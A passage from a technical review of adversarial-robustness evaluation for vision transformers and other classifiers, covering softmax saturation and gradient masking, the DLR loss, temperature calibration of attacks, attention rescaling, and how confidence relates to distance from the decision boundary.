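| 120 | $9\times10^{-51}$ | $8\times10^{-53}$ | 0 | 0 |

Scaling up the two logits reduces the entropy almost to zero but does not change the distance from the image to the decision boundary, because the logits are still equal on the same images.

The two terms vanish at different gaps because computers store numbers near 0 more finely than numbers near 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits and a separate exponent, so it can represent $1.5\times10^{-8}$ accurately, but the largest value it can represent below 1 is about $1 - 6\times10^{-8}$. $p_y$ therefore rounds to exactly 1 once the gap reaches about 16.6, so at a gap of 18 the correct class has dropped out of the gradient. The wrong class's term becomes zero only when it is too small to represent, at a gap between 87 and 104 depending on how the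 hardware handles the smallest numbers.

At a gap of 18, the gradient is nonzero but may point the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3. Brightening widens the gap, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the calculation omits the correct class, leaving only the rate of 1, so FGSM brightens the pixel. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't correct the error. PGD can recover in later steps, because the missing term returns as soon as the gap shrinks below 16.6.

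Gaps of this size occur in practice. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports the gaps of three conventional ResNets. On CIFAR-10 the median was 14.4 and the 90th percentile 21.0, so at least a tenth of the images lay in the range where the correct class drops out. The medians on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were lower, at 5.5 and 8.3. All of these are far below 87, which suggests that ordinary over-confidence distorts the gradient on some images but rarely removes it.

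The ViTs with near-one-hot outputs in Lemarchant and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. PGD reduced the accuracy of ViT-S/16 to 6.50%, so the attack had usable gradients.

Both limits depend on the arithmetic's precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the correct class's term vanishes at a gap of about 7.6, and the wrong class's term vanishes at about 17. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limits are about 37 and 745, respectively.

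### A model with vanishing gradients

Croce and Hein demonstrated a complete failure of this kind in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They ran 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.031, on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence in 2019. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, and this change alone made PGD far more effective.

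The network had a clean accuracy of 81.30% on the full test set. An attack on the cross-entropy loss, with automatic step sizes but no rescaling, reduced accuracy only to 79.67%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 47.99%. The complete AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%, so about half of the robustness measured with the cross-entropy attack was an artefact of the loss.

To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three largest logits, then

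$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

A constant added to all logits cancels within each difference, and a constant that multiplies them all cancels in the ratio. If the first class is correct, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of $-2/4 = -0.5$, and so do logits of 300, 180 and 60. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit.

AutoAttack uses a version that targets one chosen class $t$ at a time and tries nine classes. It replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without the change to the denominator, targeting the third-ranked class would give a loss of exactly −1 for any correctly classified image, and the attacker would again have no gradient. Under this version, the Atzmon network's accuracy was 41.16%.

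Across the deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the targeted DLR attack was at most 12 points worse than the best attack on the same model, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse. The largest gap was on a ResNet-110 that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under targeted DLR. Rounding may not explain every such case. A defence can also make the logits themselves a discontinuous function of the image, and rescaling the loss does not help then. On one such defence, accuracy was 32.34% under targeted DLR and 20.44% under Square Attack.

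The Carlini–Wagner loss also avoids the softmax, but it depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too.

### Removing the illusion with a temperature

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran the clearest controlled experiment, though on text rather than images. They trained DeBERTa, a transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then changed only the temperature. The original model's average confidence was 97.08%, compared with 99.98% for an over-confident version and 50.00007% for an under-confident one. All three classified 88.96% of clean reviews correctly.

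The four attacks make small changes to words or characters. They rely on finding which change lowers the probability of the correct class, but when the model is extremely confident, none of the changes affects that probability much.

| Version | BAE (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | DeepWordBug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Over-confident | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
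| Over-confident, calibrated for the attack | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Under-confident | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Under-confident, calibrated for the attack | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Under-confident, temperature searched | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Under three of the four attacks, the over-confident version appears about three times as robust as the original. In the calibrated rows, the attacker fits a temperature on clean validation reviews, searches for adversarial texts on the rescaled model, and tries them on the unmodified one. This removes nearly all of the over-confident version's advantage. Because these texts fool the model as its owner runs it, the robustness figures measured without calibration were wrong.

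For the under-confident version, ordinary calibration did not help. Raina and colleagues warn that fitting a temperature by gradient descent is sensitive to its settings and may miss the best value. A direct search for the temperature that maximizes DeepWordBug's success rate on validation data worked better.

The same thing can happen by accident. One published form of adversarial training, adapted to text, produced models with an average confidence of 99.97% because it normalised gradients during training. Their accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07% before calibration and 23.08% after. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a similar case in images. A defence that weighted training images differently looked robust to standard PGD but lost accuracy when the attacker rescaled the logits.

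Unlike temperature applied after training, temperature during training changes what the network learns. Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200 and then calibrated the model before attacking it. Accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 21.11% to 35.18%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Because calibration had removed the numerical effect, this gain is better evidence of real robustness than any figure for the over-confident version in the table.

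### Rescaling at every step

A single temperature still leaves large logit gaps on some images and small ones on others. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead rescales each image's logits at each step so that the gap equals a chosen value $t$. The attack multiplies the logits by $t$ divided by the current gap, and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients.

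An earlier version of the method fixed $t$ at 1. The new version chooses the $t$ that maximises the ratio of the useful part of the gradient to the worst possible rounding error. For two classes and an image that is still correctly classified, this means maximising $t/(1+e^t)$, which gives $t \approx 1.28$ and a confidence of 0.78. With more classes, the best $t$ depends on all the logits, so the attacker has to recompute it as the image changes.

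On the Atzmon network, a 100-step attack with this loss reduced accuracy to 40.12%, compared with 79.12% for plain cross-entropy and 39.77% for AutoAttack, which needs at least 4,900 steps. The differences on the other CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 were much smaller, between 0.6 and 3.2 points.

Yu and colleagues attribute the general improvement to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes the weights $p_k$ that the wrong classes receive in the gradient. That change alone could make an attack stronger or weaker, even without rounding errors. Running the plain cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects, because most of a two-point difference should disappear if rounding caused it.

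The method does not replace a varied set of attacks. On one adversarially trained network it left 47.05%, seven points above AutoAttack.

### Saturation inside the attention blocks

A vision transformer has other softmaxes besides the one at its output. Each attention block uses one to turn scores for pairs of tokens into attention weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

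Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values computed from the tokens, $d$ is the dimension of each query, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) argues that these softmaxes also saturate and weaken attacks on ViTs.

If one token's score is far above the rest, its attention weight $a_i$ rounds to 1 and the others round to 0. The derivative of a weight is $a_i(1-a_i)$ with respect to its own token's score and $-a_i a_j$ with respect to another token's score, so all these derivatives vanish. The attacker can then no longer use the gradient to find how a pixel changes which token receives attention. Some gradient still reaches the pixels through the values $V$ and through the connections that add each block's input to its output, so the attack weakens but does not fail completely.

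This saturation is separate from saturation of the class probabilities. A model with diffuse outputs can have near-one-hot attention, and dividing the output logits by a constant does not change that attention. Jain and Dutta plotted the difference between the two largest scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16, with axes that extend to about 40 for the first block, 200 for the sixth and 1,000 for the twelfth.

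Their attack first looks for a better $\lambda$ for each block. Starting from random noise, it takes ten gradient steps on these factors to maximise the distance between the features of the rescaled and original models, keeping every factor between $10^{-7}$ and 1. It then runs an ordinary attack such as PGD on the rescaled model. Jain and Dutta choose the factors on training data and keep them fixed for all test images, according to their *Supplementary*.

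For an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, 100-step PGD with and without the scaling gave these accuracies:

| Budget | CIFAR-10, PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, with scaling (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, with scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.43 | 87.31 | 62.47 | 62.03 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.76 | 41.87 | 38.46 |
| 8/255 | 61.10 | 58.01 | 30.01 | 27.02 |
| 12/255 | 48.87 | 43.48 | 27.46 | 22.13 |
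| 16/255 | 42.96 | 35.41 | 24.97 | 19.30 |

The effect grew from 2.4 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 3 to nearly 6 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, scaling lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 29.75% to 26.12%. Scaling also strengthened attacks on Swin and on LeViT, a faster transformer.

Attacks that avoid the output softmax also improved, which output saturation cannot explain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 59.98% to 57.73% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and from 60.03% to 57.94% with the DLR loss.

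Rescaling attention scores changes the model's features and decisions, so accuracy at a budget of zero also changes. Raina and colleagues tested their adversarial texts on the original model, but Jain and Dutta's clean figures indicate that Jain and Dutta measured accuracy on the rescaled one. Part of the drop they report could therefore come from the rescaled model being actually less robust than the original.

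Running AutoAttack on the unscaled models partly settles this. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The last two columns are for models that Jain and Dutta trained by applying their scaling step every few epochs.

| Training method | PGD (%) | PGD with scaling (%) | AutoAttack (%) | New training, PGD (%) | New training, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
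| PGD | 59.12 | 54.24 | 53.14 | 58.12 | 56.61 |
| TRADES | 60.12 | 55.49 | 54.03 | 59.01 | 57.34 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 60.48 | 56.84 | 56.03 | 59.78 | 57.73 |
| Mo and colleagues' ViT recipe | 60.03 | 56.12 | 55.03 | 58.46 | 56.79 |
| XCiT-S12 | 61.48 | 57.06 | 56.14 | 59.94 | 57.42 |

The first four rows use ViT-B/16, and XCiT-S12 is another transformer. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Plain PGD overestimates the robustness of the original models by 4 to 6 points. As a result, every newly trained model ranks below its original version under PGD but above it under AutoAttack. Anyone comparing the two versions by PGD alone would choose the less robust one in every case.

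There is good evidence that PGD is too weak here, but it is less certain that floating-point underflow in the attention blocks is the reason. XCiT normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, which limits how large the scores can be, yet PGD overestimates its robustness by about as much.

A simpler experiment, with one $\lambda$ for all blocks, also gave puzzling results. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 raised accuracy under PGD from 61.10% to 66.78% while clean accuracy fell, as one would expect if saturation hides gradients. But setting $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$ should make attention nearly uniform unless the scores differ by thousands, and the model still classified 86.23% of clean images correctly. Either attention contributes little in this model or the scores are very large.

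### Label smoothing as a defence

Diffuse outputs can also make a model look robust. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and Ruan (2020) found that a convolutional network trained with label smoothing kept up to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. They did not accept this as robustness, because the effect was unstable across attacks and failed against adversarial images transferred from a normally trained network. PGD had missed these images even though they were within its perturbation limit.

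Rounding cannot be why these attacks fail, because label smoothing of 0.1 keeps the probability of the correct class near 0.9, so $p_y - 1$ is about −0.1, which any format stores easily. A more likely cause is the shape of the logits. If the network learns to produce the best logit gap for smoothed labels all around its training images, small changes to the pixels barely change the gap, and its gradient gives little indication of where the decision boundary lies. The wrong classes also receive nearly equal weights in the loss gradient, so their contributions can cancel. Lowering the temperature would concentrate the gradient on one wrong class, but it cannot make the logits more sensitive to the pixels.

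*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately builds such a case. Its "Mask-AT" combines one-step adversarial training, a larger random starting perturbation and label smoothing. The model resists PGD better and keeps high clean accuracy, but the paper attributes much of that resistance to gradient masking in a small neighbourhood of the training data. It also notes that moderate label smoothing can help real robustness, but too much reduces it.

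Croce and Hein's results include a related published defence, Wang and Zhang's 2019 bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs the training labels as well as the images. One of its models had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% at 8/255. Its accuracy was 69.62% under the cross-entropy attack, 66.77% under Square Attack, 29.73% under the targeted DLR attack and 26.93% under the full AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, missed most of the adversarial images that the targeted attack found. Because the method changes more than the labels, the result does not isolate their effect, but 26.93% is still well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network.

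### Before comparing models of different entropy

Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation. When comparing a vision transformer with near-one-hot outputs to one with diffuse outputs, this means fitting a temperature to each model, or rescaling the gap at every step as Yu and colleagues do, and then checking each adversarial image on the original model. It also helps to report what share of the input gradient is exactly zero and which arithmetic precision the attack used.

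Rescaling is not enough for a model trained with soft targets, because the logits themselves may be the problem. Such a model needs to be tested with targeted attacks, a gradient-free attack and adversarial images transferred from a model with different training. AutoAttack includes the first two, and Yu and colleagues still used its published results as their reference in 2025. The choice of attack can matter a lot for a transformer. Shao and colleagues' T2T-ViT-14 did far worse under AutoAttack than under PGD.

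Raising the budget is another way to check whether an attack is failing. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Jain and Dutta raised the budget of a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and found that a conventionally adversarially trained ViT still classified some images correctly at 100/255. The version trained with attention scaling fell to zero accuracy at 65/255, although it was the more robust of the two under AutoAttack at 8/255. When the scaling was added to the attack, both models fell to zero near 60/255.

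## Whether confident predictions are harder to attack

Fixing the numerical problems in an attack does not settle whether confident predictions are more robust. For a linear classifier, an input's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the gap between the logits of the two classes that tie there and how quickly that gap changes with the input. A wider gap makes the prediction more confident and, if the rate of change is the same, means an attacker needs a larger perturbation to overturn it. But a confident prediction can still lie close to the boundary if the gap changes quickly.

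### The distance formula

Suppose each logit is a linear function of the pixels and the model predicts class $i$. A rival class $j$ takes over when the gap between them, $g = z_i - z_j$, reaches zero. With a per-pixel budget of $\epsilon$, the best attack is a full step on every pixel, as in FGSM, here in the direction that shrinks the gap. It reduces the gap by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x g\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. The smallest budget that closes the gap is therefore

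$$d = \frac{g}{\|\nabla_x g\|_1}$$

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the Euclidean norm of the gradient replaces the sum. With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest such ratio across the other classes, and the class with the smallest ratio may not be the one with the second-highest score.

The table applies the formula to three invented two-class models, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

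| Model | Logit gap | Confidence | Gradient norm | Distance (brightness steps out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.982 | 100 | 10.2 |
| A, with $T = 2$ | 2 | 0.881 | 50 | 10.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.982 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| C | 8 | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Models A and B are equally confident, but changing A's prediction takes a perturbation ten times larger than changing B's. Model C is the most confident, yet a perturbation one-fifth the size of A's is enough to change its prediction. Raising A's softmax temperature lowers its confidence but doesn't change the size of the perturbation needed, because it divides the gap between the logits and the gradient of that gap by the same number.

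Within a single linear two-class model, the gradient is the same for every image, so the most confident predictions are the hardest to attack. With many classes, confidence is a less reliable guide even to the gap. A model that gives its top class 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others has a gap of 7.8, while one that gives its top class 0.95 and the rest to one other class has a gap of only 2.9. Label smoothing encourages the even spread, so a model trained with it can be under-confident and still have wide gaps.

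The last layer of a deep network is linear in the features it receives, although the network as a whole is not linear in the pixels. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to this layer. The distance from an image's features to the boundary between two classes is the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The formula leaves out how far the features move when the pixels change.

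They tested whether the logit gap still ranks images correctly by their distance in pixels from the decision boundary. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they estimated this distance for all 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The rank correlation between the distance and the logit gap reached 0.86. At that value, the two measures put a random pair of images in the same order about 93% of the time.

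Two of the networks had much weaker correlations, and in those networks the gap was a poor way to find vulnerable images. The result may also not hold for ordinary vision transformers, because adversarial training indirectly encourages a network's output to change slowly with the pixels. Without that training, a typical attack can change the prediction for nearly every image.

### Under-confident transformers with distant boundaries

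Kim and colleagues started from an apparent contradiction. On ImageNet, the convolutional networks ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 were over-confident, while the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T were under-confident. Yet the transformers seemed harder to attack. All four networks used weights published by PyTorch. The choice of weights matters, because the ViT-B/16 that Hekler and colleagues took from timm was over-confident.

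Kim and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary by moving each correctly classified image along its FGSM direction, computed once, until the predicted class changed. These distances tended to be greater for the transformers. Each is only an upper limit on the true distance, since a different perturbation might reach a boundary sooner.

They then followed the features along the way. They divided a path of length 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, into 50 equal steps and recorded the output of the penultimate layer, $z^{(n)}$, after each one. With $d^{(n)} = z^{(n)} - z^{(n-1)}$ for the movement at step $n$, the turning angle is

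$$\theta^{(n)} = \arccos\frac{d^{(n)}\cdot d^{(n+1)}}{\|d^{(n)}\|\,\|d^{(n+1)}\|}$$

If the network were linear along the path, every angle would be zero. The angles stayed small in the convolutional networks. In the transformers, they were large over the first few steps and then fell, so the features followed a curve and then a nearly straight line.

The same pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues averaged over 1,000 directions for ten images, so it does not depend on one special direction. They also ruled out a zigzag path, because the angle between the first movement and the total movement so far rose and then levelled off instead of oscillating.

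The transformers' images fall into two groups according to their first turning angle. Images with a small angle lie in nearly linear regions, and their features move only a short distance to reach the boundary, while the features of images with a large angle, which lie in curved regions, move much farther. The histogram of distances in feature space therefore had two peaks for ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

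Ten steps of iterative FGSM also succeeded less often on images in curved regions, which made the transformers more robust overall than the convolutional networks. This attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so in principle it can follow a curve. But the total perturbation was limited to 0.001 or 0.002, the length of one or two steps on the path above, so the attack may never have left the curved region.

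### The random jump

Kim and colleagues avoided the curved path by adding random noise, with a typical size of 0.05 per pixel value, and computing the FGSM direction at the noisy image. The features then moved almost straight, and for most of Swin-T's images the boundary was closer than it had been from the original image. ViT-B/16 needed noise of 0.20 to leave its curved regions. Kim and colleagues conclude that a boundary lies near the original image but the curved path misses it, which in their view explains why the transformers are both under-confident and robust.

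A gap that depends on two pixel values, $u$ and $v$, shows how a gradient can miss a nearby boundary:

$$g(u,v) = 2 - 0.1\,u - 10\,v^2$$

At the original image, where $u = v = 0$, the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero. FGSM therefore changes only $u$, and must change it by 20 units to reach the decision boundary. If a random jump first moves $v$ to 0.1, the derivative with respect to $v$ becomes −2. FGSM then changes both pixels and needs only another 0.34 units. The nearest boundary is 0.44 units from the original image, so the first attack overestimated the distance by a factor of 45. If transformers behave this way, part of their measured robustness is due to gradient masking.

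The experiment on Swin-T doesn't prove this, because the jump is itself a large perturbation and is not included in the reported length. Noise of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, more than the usual budgets of 4 or 8. A boundary close to the noisy image need not be close to the original, even though random noise does little damage for its size. In a linear model with 150,000 pixel values and equally large derivatives, random noise typically changes the gap about 390 times less than an FGSM step of the same size.

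A cleaner test would compute the attack direction at the noisy image, apply it to the original image and measure the whole perturbation. Kim and colleagues come close with a second kind of jump, which starts at the original image and follows the direction found at the noisy one. This jump shortens the remaining path further, but they again measure only from the end of the jump, which leaves out the jump itself.

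Self-attention is only one source of the curvature. Its scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the image, so they do not respond linearly to a perturbation. In Swin-T, the activation function GELU contributed most to the first turning angle, adding an average of 43 degrees per layer, compared with 40 for self-attention and 23 for layer normalisation. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In ResNet50, ReLU added 19 degrees, and the convolutions added none because they are linear. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELU and layer normalisation, behaved like the transformers.

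Changing a transformer's training targets can also reverse its calibration and reduce its robustness, with almost no change in architecture. DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, was under-confident and comparatively robust, but a version distilled from a convolutional teacher was over-confident and easier to attack. The distilled version's layers contributed only slightly less curvature, with self-attention at 38 degrees instead of 44 and GELU at 41 instead of 46.

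Kim and colleagues also found that Swin-T's training loss on images that ended up in curved regions hardly changed after about 30 of 300 epochs. They describe these images as trapped. The network may have reached flat spots around them, where small changes to the pixels barely affect the output and the gradient is a poor guide to the boundary. That would fit the gradient-masking explanation, but they did not test it.

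### Comparisons under matched training

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, their accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 reduced DeiT-S to 22.1% and ResNet-50 to 17.8%. Both fell to zero at 4/255, a budget about 16 times as large, whereas the transformer should have kept its advantage under a strong attack if self-attention itself made it robust.

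With 50,000 test images, a 4-point lead is too large to be chance. But it may not come from the architecture, because DeiT-S was trained with soft targets from mixup and CutMix, and ResNet-50 was not.

Bai and colleagues then repeated the comparison after adversarial training, with attacks at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
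| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

DeiT-S scores 9 points higher than the standard ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, but replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 removes the difference. PGD overestimates the robustness of both GELU models by 4.8 points. If curved regions hid more decision boundaries from PGD in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50, the overestimate should be larger for DeiT-S. But adversarial training may have flattened those regions, so this is weaker evidence about the transformers Kim and colleagues tested, which were trained without it.

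The two architectures still needed different training recipes. DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD when trained with strong data augmentation from the start, but about 44% when the augmentation increased gradually over the first ten epochs. When trained with ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S reached 31.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD, more than 8 points below the value in the table.

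Patch attacks give a clearer example of a training effect that looks like an architectural one. The attacker pastes textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

Later reviews mostly agree that architecture alone does not determine robustness. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes early claims of transformer robustness to comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the two architectures are comparably robust under identical conditions. It also describes experiments that used a few convolutions instead of the usual division into patches. ConvNeXt was the most robust to attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while ViT generalised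 better to threats not included in training.

Some results favour transformers. In the benchmark of *EasyRobust* (2025), adversarially trained ViTs outperform convolutional networks. The benchmark leaves out the largest models for fairness, but the training recipe could still affect the results. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Dingeto and Kim that makes ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. It also cites Mo and colleagues, who found in 2022 that transformers with standard training have no reliable advantage.

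The choice of attack can also make one family of models look more robust than another. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) presents an attack designed for ViTs that uses only the predicted labels. ViTs looked more robust than ResNet50 and VGG16 under similar attacks designed for convolutional networks, and the paper suggests that this choice of attack influenced earlier conclusions. These attacks do not use the model's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot be the only reason a ViT looks robust.

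The evidence supports a narrow version of Kim and colleagues' finding. Some transformers resist simple attacks better than convolutional networks when the perturbations are very small, but this advantage depends heavily on training, and fairer comparisons have not consistently found it.

### Calibration of easily attacked images

Comparing images within one network avoids differences in architecture and training. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) ranked clean test images by the Euclidean length of the perturbation that a Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change the prediction. They divided the images into ten equally sized groups and computed accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each.

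The models were a ResNet-29 with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet with 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 with 77.7% on ImageNet. All three are convolutional, so the results are only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

Average confidence rose with distance to the boundary, as expected. Accuracy also rose but was below confidence in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack, and it was close to zero for the hardest. The exception was ImageNet's least robust group, which was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

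This pattern arises partly because wrong predictions often lie close to the boundary with the correct class, which makes errors more common among easily attacked images. These networks were less confident on such images, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy. Networks trained from different random starting points also disagreed more on these images.

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to choose a different amount of label smoothing for each group of training images. If $t_r$ is the target probability of the correct class in group $r$, they update it after every epoch:

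$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the confidence and accuracy come from validation images in the corresponding group. If the network is over-confident on those images, the target falls. The training images are grouped by distance to the boundary, which still separates them even though the network fits them so closely that its confidence is near 100% on all of them.

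| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ECE (%) | CIFAR-100, ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 corrupted, ECE (%) | ImageNet corrupted, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Fixed smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Adaptive smoothing with a single group already adjusts the targets to the validation results, so comparing it with ten groups shows how much sorting images by robustness helps. Sorting roughly halves the error on CIFAR-10 and reduces it by about a seventh on clean CIFAR-100 images. With the method, a network trained on CIFAR-10 also produced fewer low-entropy outputs on CIFAR-100 images, whose classes it had not learned. The method is meant to improve calibration, and Qin and colleagues do not claim that it makes images harder to attack.

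### What stability adds to confidence

Running an attack on every image is slow. A cheaper check is to make a few harmless changes and see whether the prediction survives. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this reveals anything that the original output does not. They applied six changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, mild blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

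$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and $D$ is the average absolute change in maximum probability.

A short inequality links this score to the logit gap. Suppose a change to the image adds a vector $\Delta$ to the logits. For a rival class $j$ to overtake the predicted class $i$, the difference $\Delta_j - \Delta_i$ has to be at least as large as the logit gap $\gamma$. That difference cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$, so a change of class requires

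$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

If the largest logit exceeds the second largest by 3 and the logits move by a Euclidean distance of 2, that gap can shrink by at most 2.83, so the prediction cannot change. Because the gap can be calculated from the original output, stability can add information about errors only if logits that start out the same tend to move by different amounts or in different directions depending on whether the prediction is correct.

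Among clean images with similar logit gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. For ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B, each with frozen pre-trained features and a new output layer, the consistency score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.891 for maximum probability and 0.895 for the logit gap. The score was also worse than maximum probability for convolutional networks, where it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

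The inequality is still useful because the gap can be used to certify predictions. Kalita and Singh measured the largest movement of the logits for each of 1,000 unlabelled images and set a threshold at about the 95th percentile of $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$. They certify a new image if its gap is above this threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000 images, the chance that it is certified and then changes class is at most 5%.

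On average, 23.2% of images received a certificate, and 98.9% of the predictions on them were correct, compared with 82.6% on the rest. The certificate covers only the six mild changes, not a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

Consistency helped when noise had inflated the confidence. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Across 19 kinds of corruption, adding consistency to confidence helped most where the networks were most over-confident. But this benefit depended on having labelled examples of similar corruption. When Kalita and Singh trained the combined detector on every family of corruption except noise, the gain on noisy images was only 0.002.

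Consistency also helped detect images attacked with ten-step PGD. The table gives the average AUROC for separating attacked from clean images on 14 convolutional networks. Each value in the reversed row is one minus the value above it. Feature movement is how far the penultimate layer's output moves under the six changes.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, low is suspicious | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
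| Maximum probability, high is suspicious | 0.630 | 0.895 | 0.977 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature movement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Kalita and Singh compare consistency with maximum probability in its usual direction, where low confidence is suspicious. An AUROC of 0.023 is still very informative, because it means that the attacked images almost always had higher confidence than the clean ones. Treating high confidence as suspicious would beat the consistency score at both larger budgets. However, an attacker could easily evade that rule by stopping sooner, and the rule would also flag the model's most confident predictions on clean images. At 2/255, consistency and feature movement are clearly better.

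An attacker who knows about the check can add a penalty for instability to the loss. With a moderate penalty at 4/255, the attack still changed 70% of predictions, while the AUROC for detecting it fell from 0.81 to 0.67. A heavy penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks changed the prediction, so most of the undetected images were harmless. The experiment covered four networks and one form of penalty. None of the tests on attacked images included a transformer, so they do not show how the check would work in the curved regions that Kim and colleagues describe.

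### Robustness to misleading text

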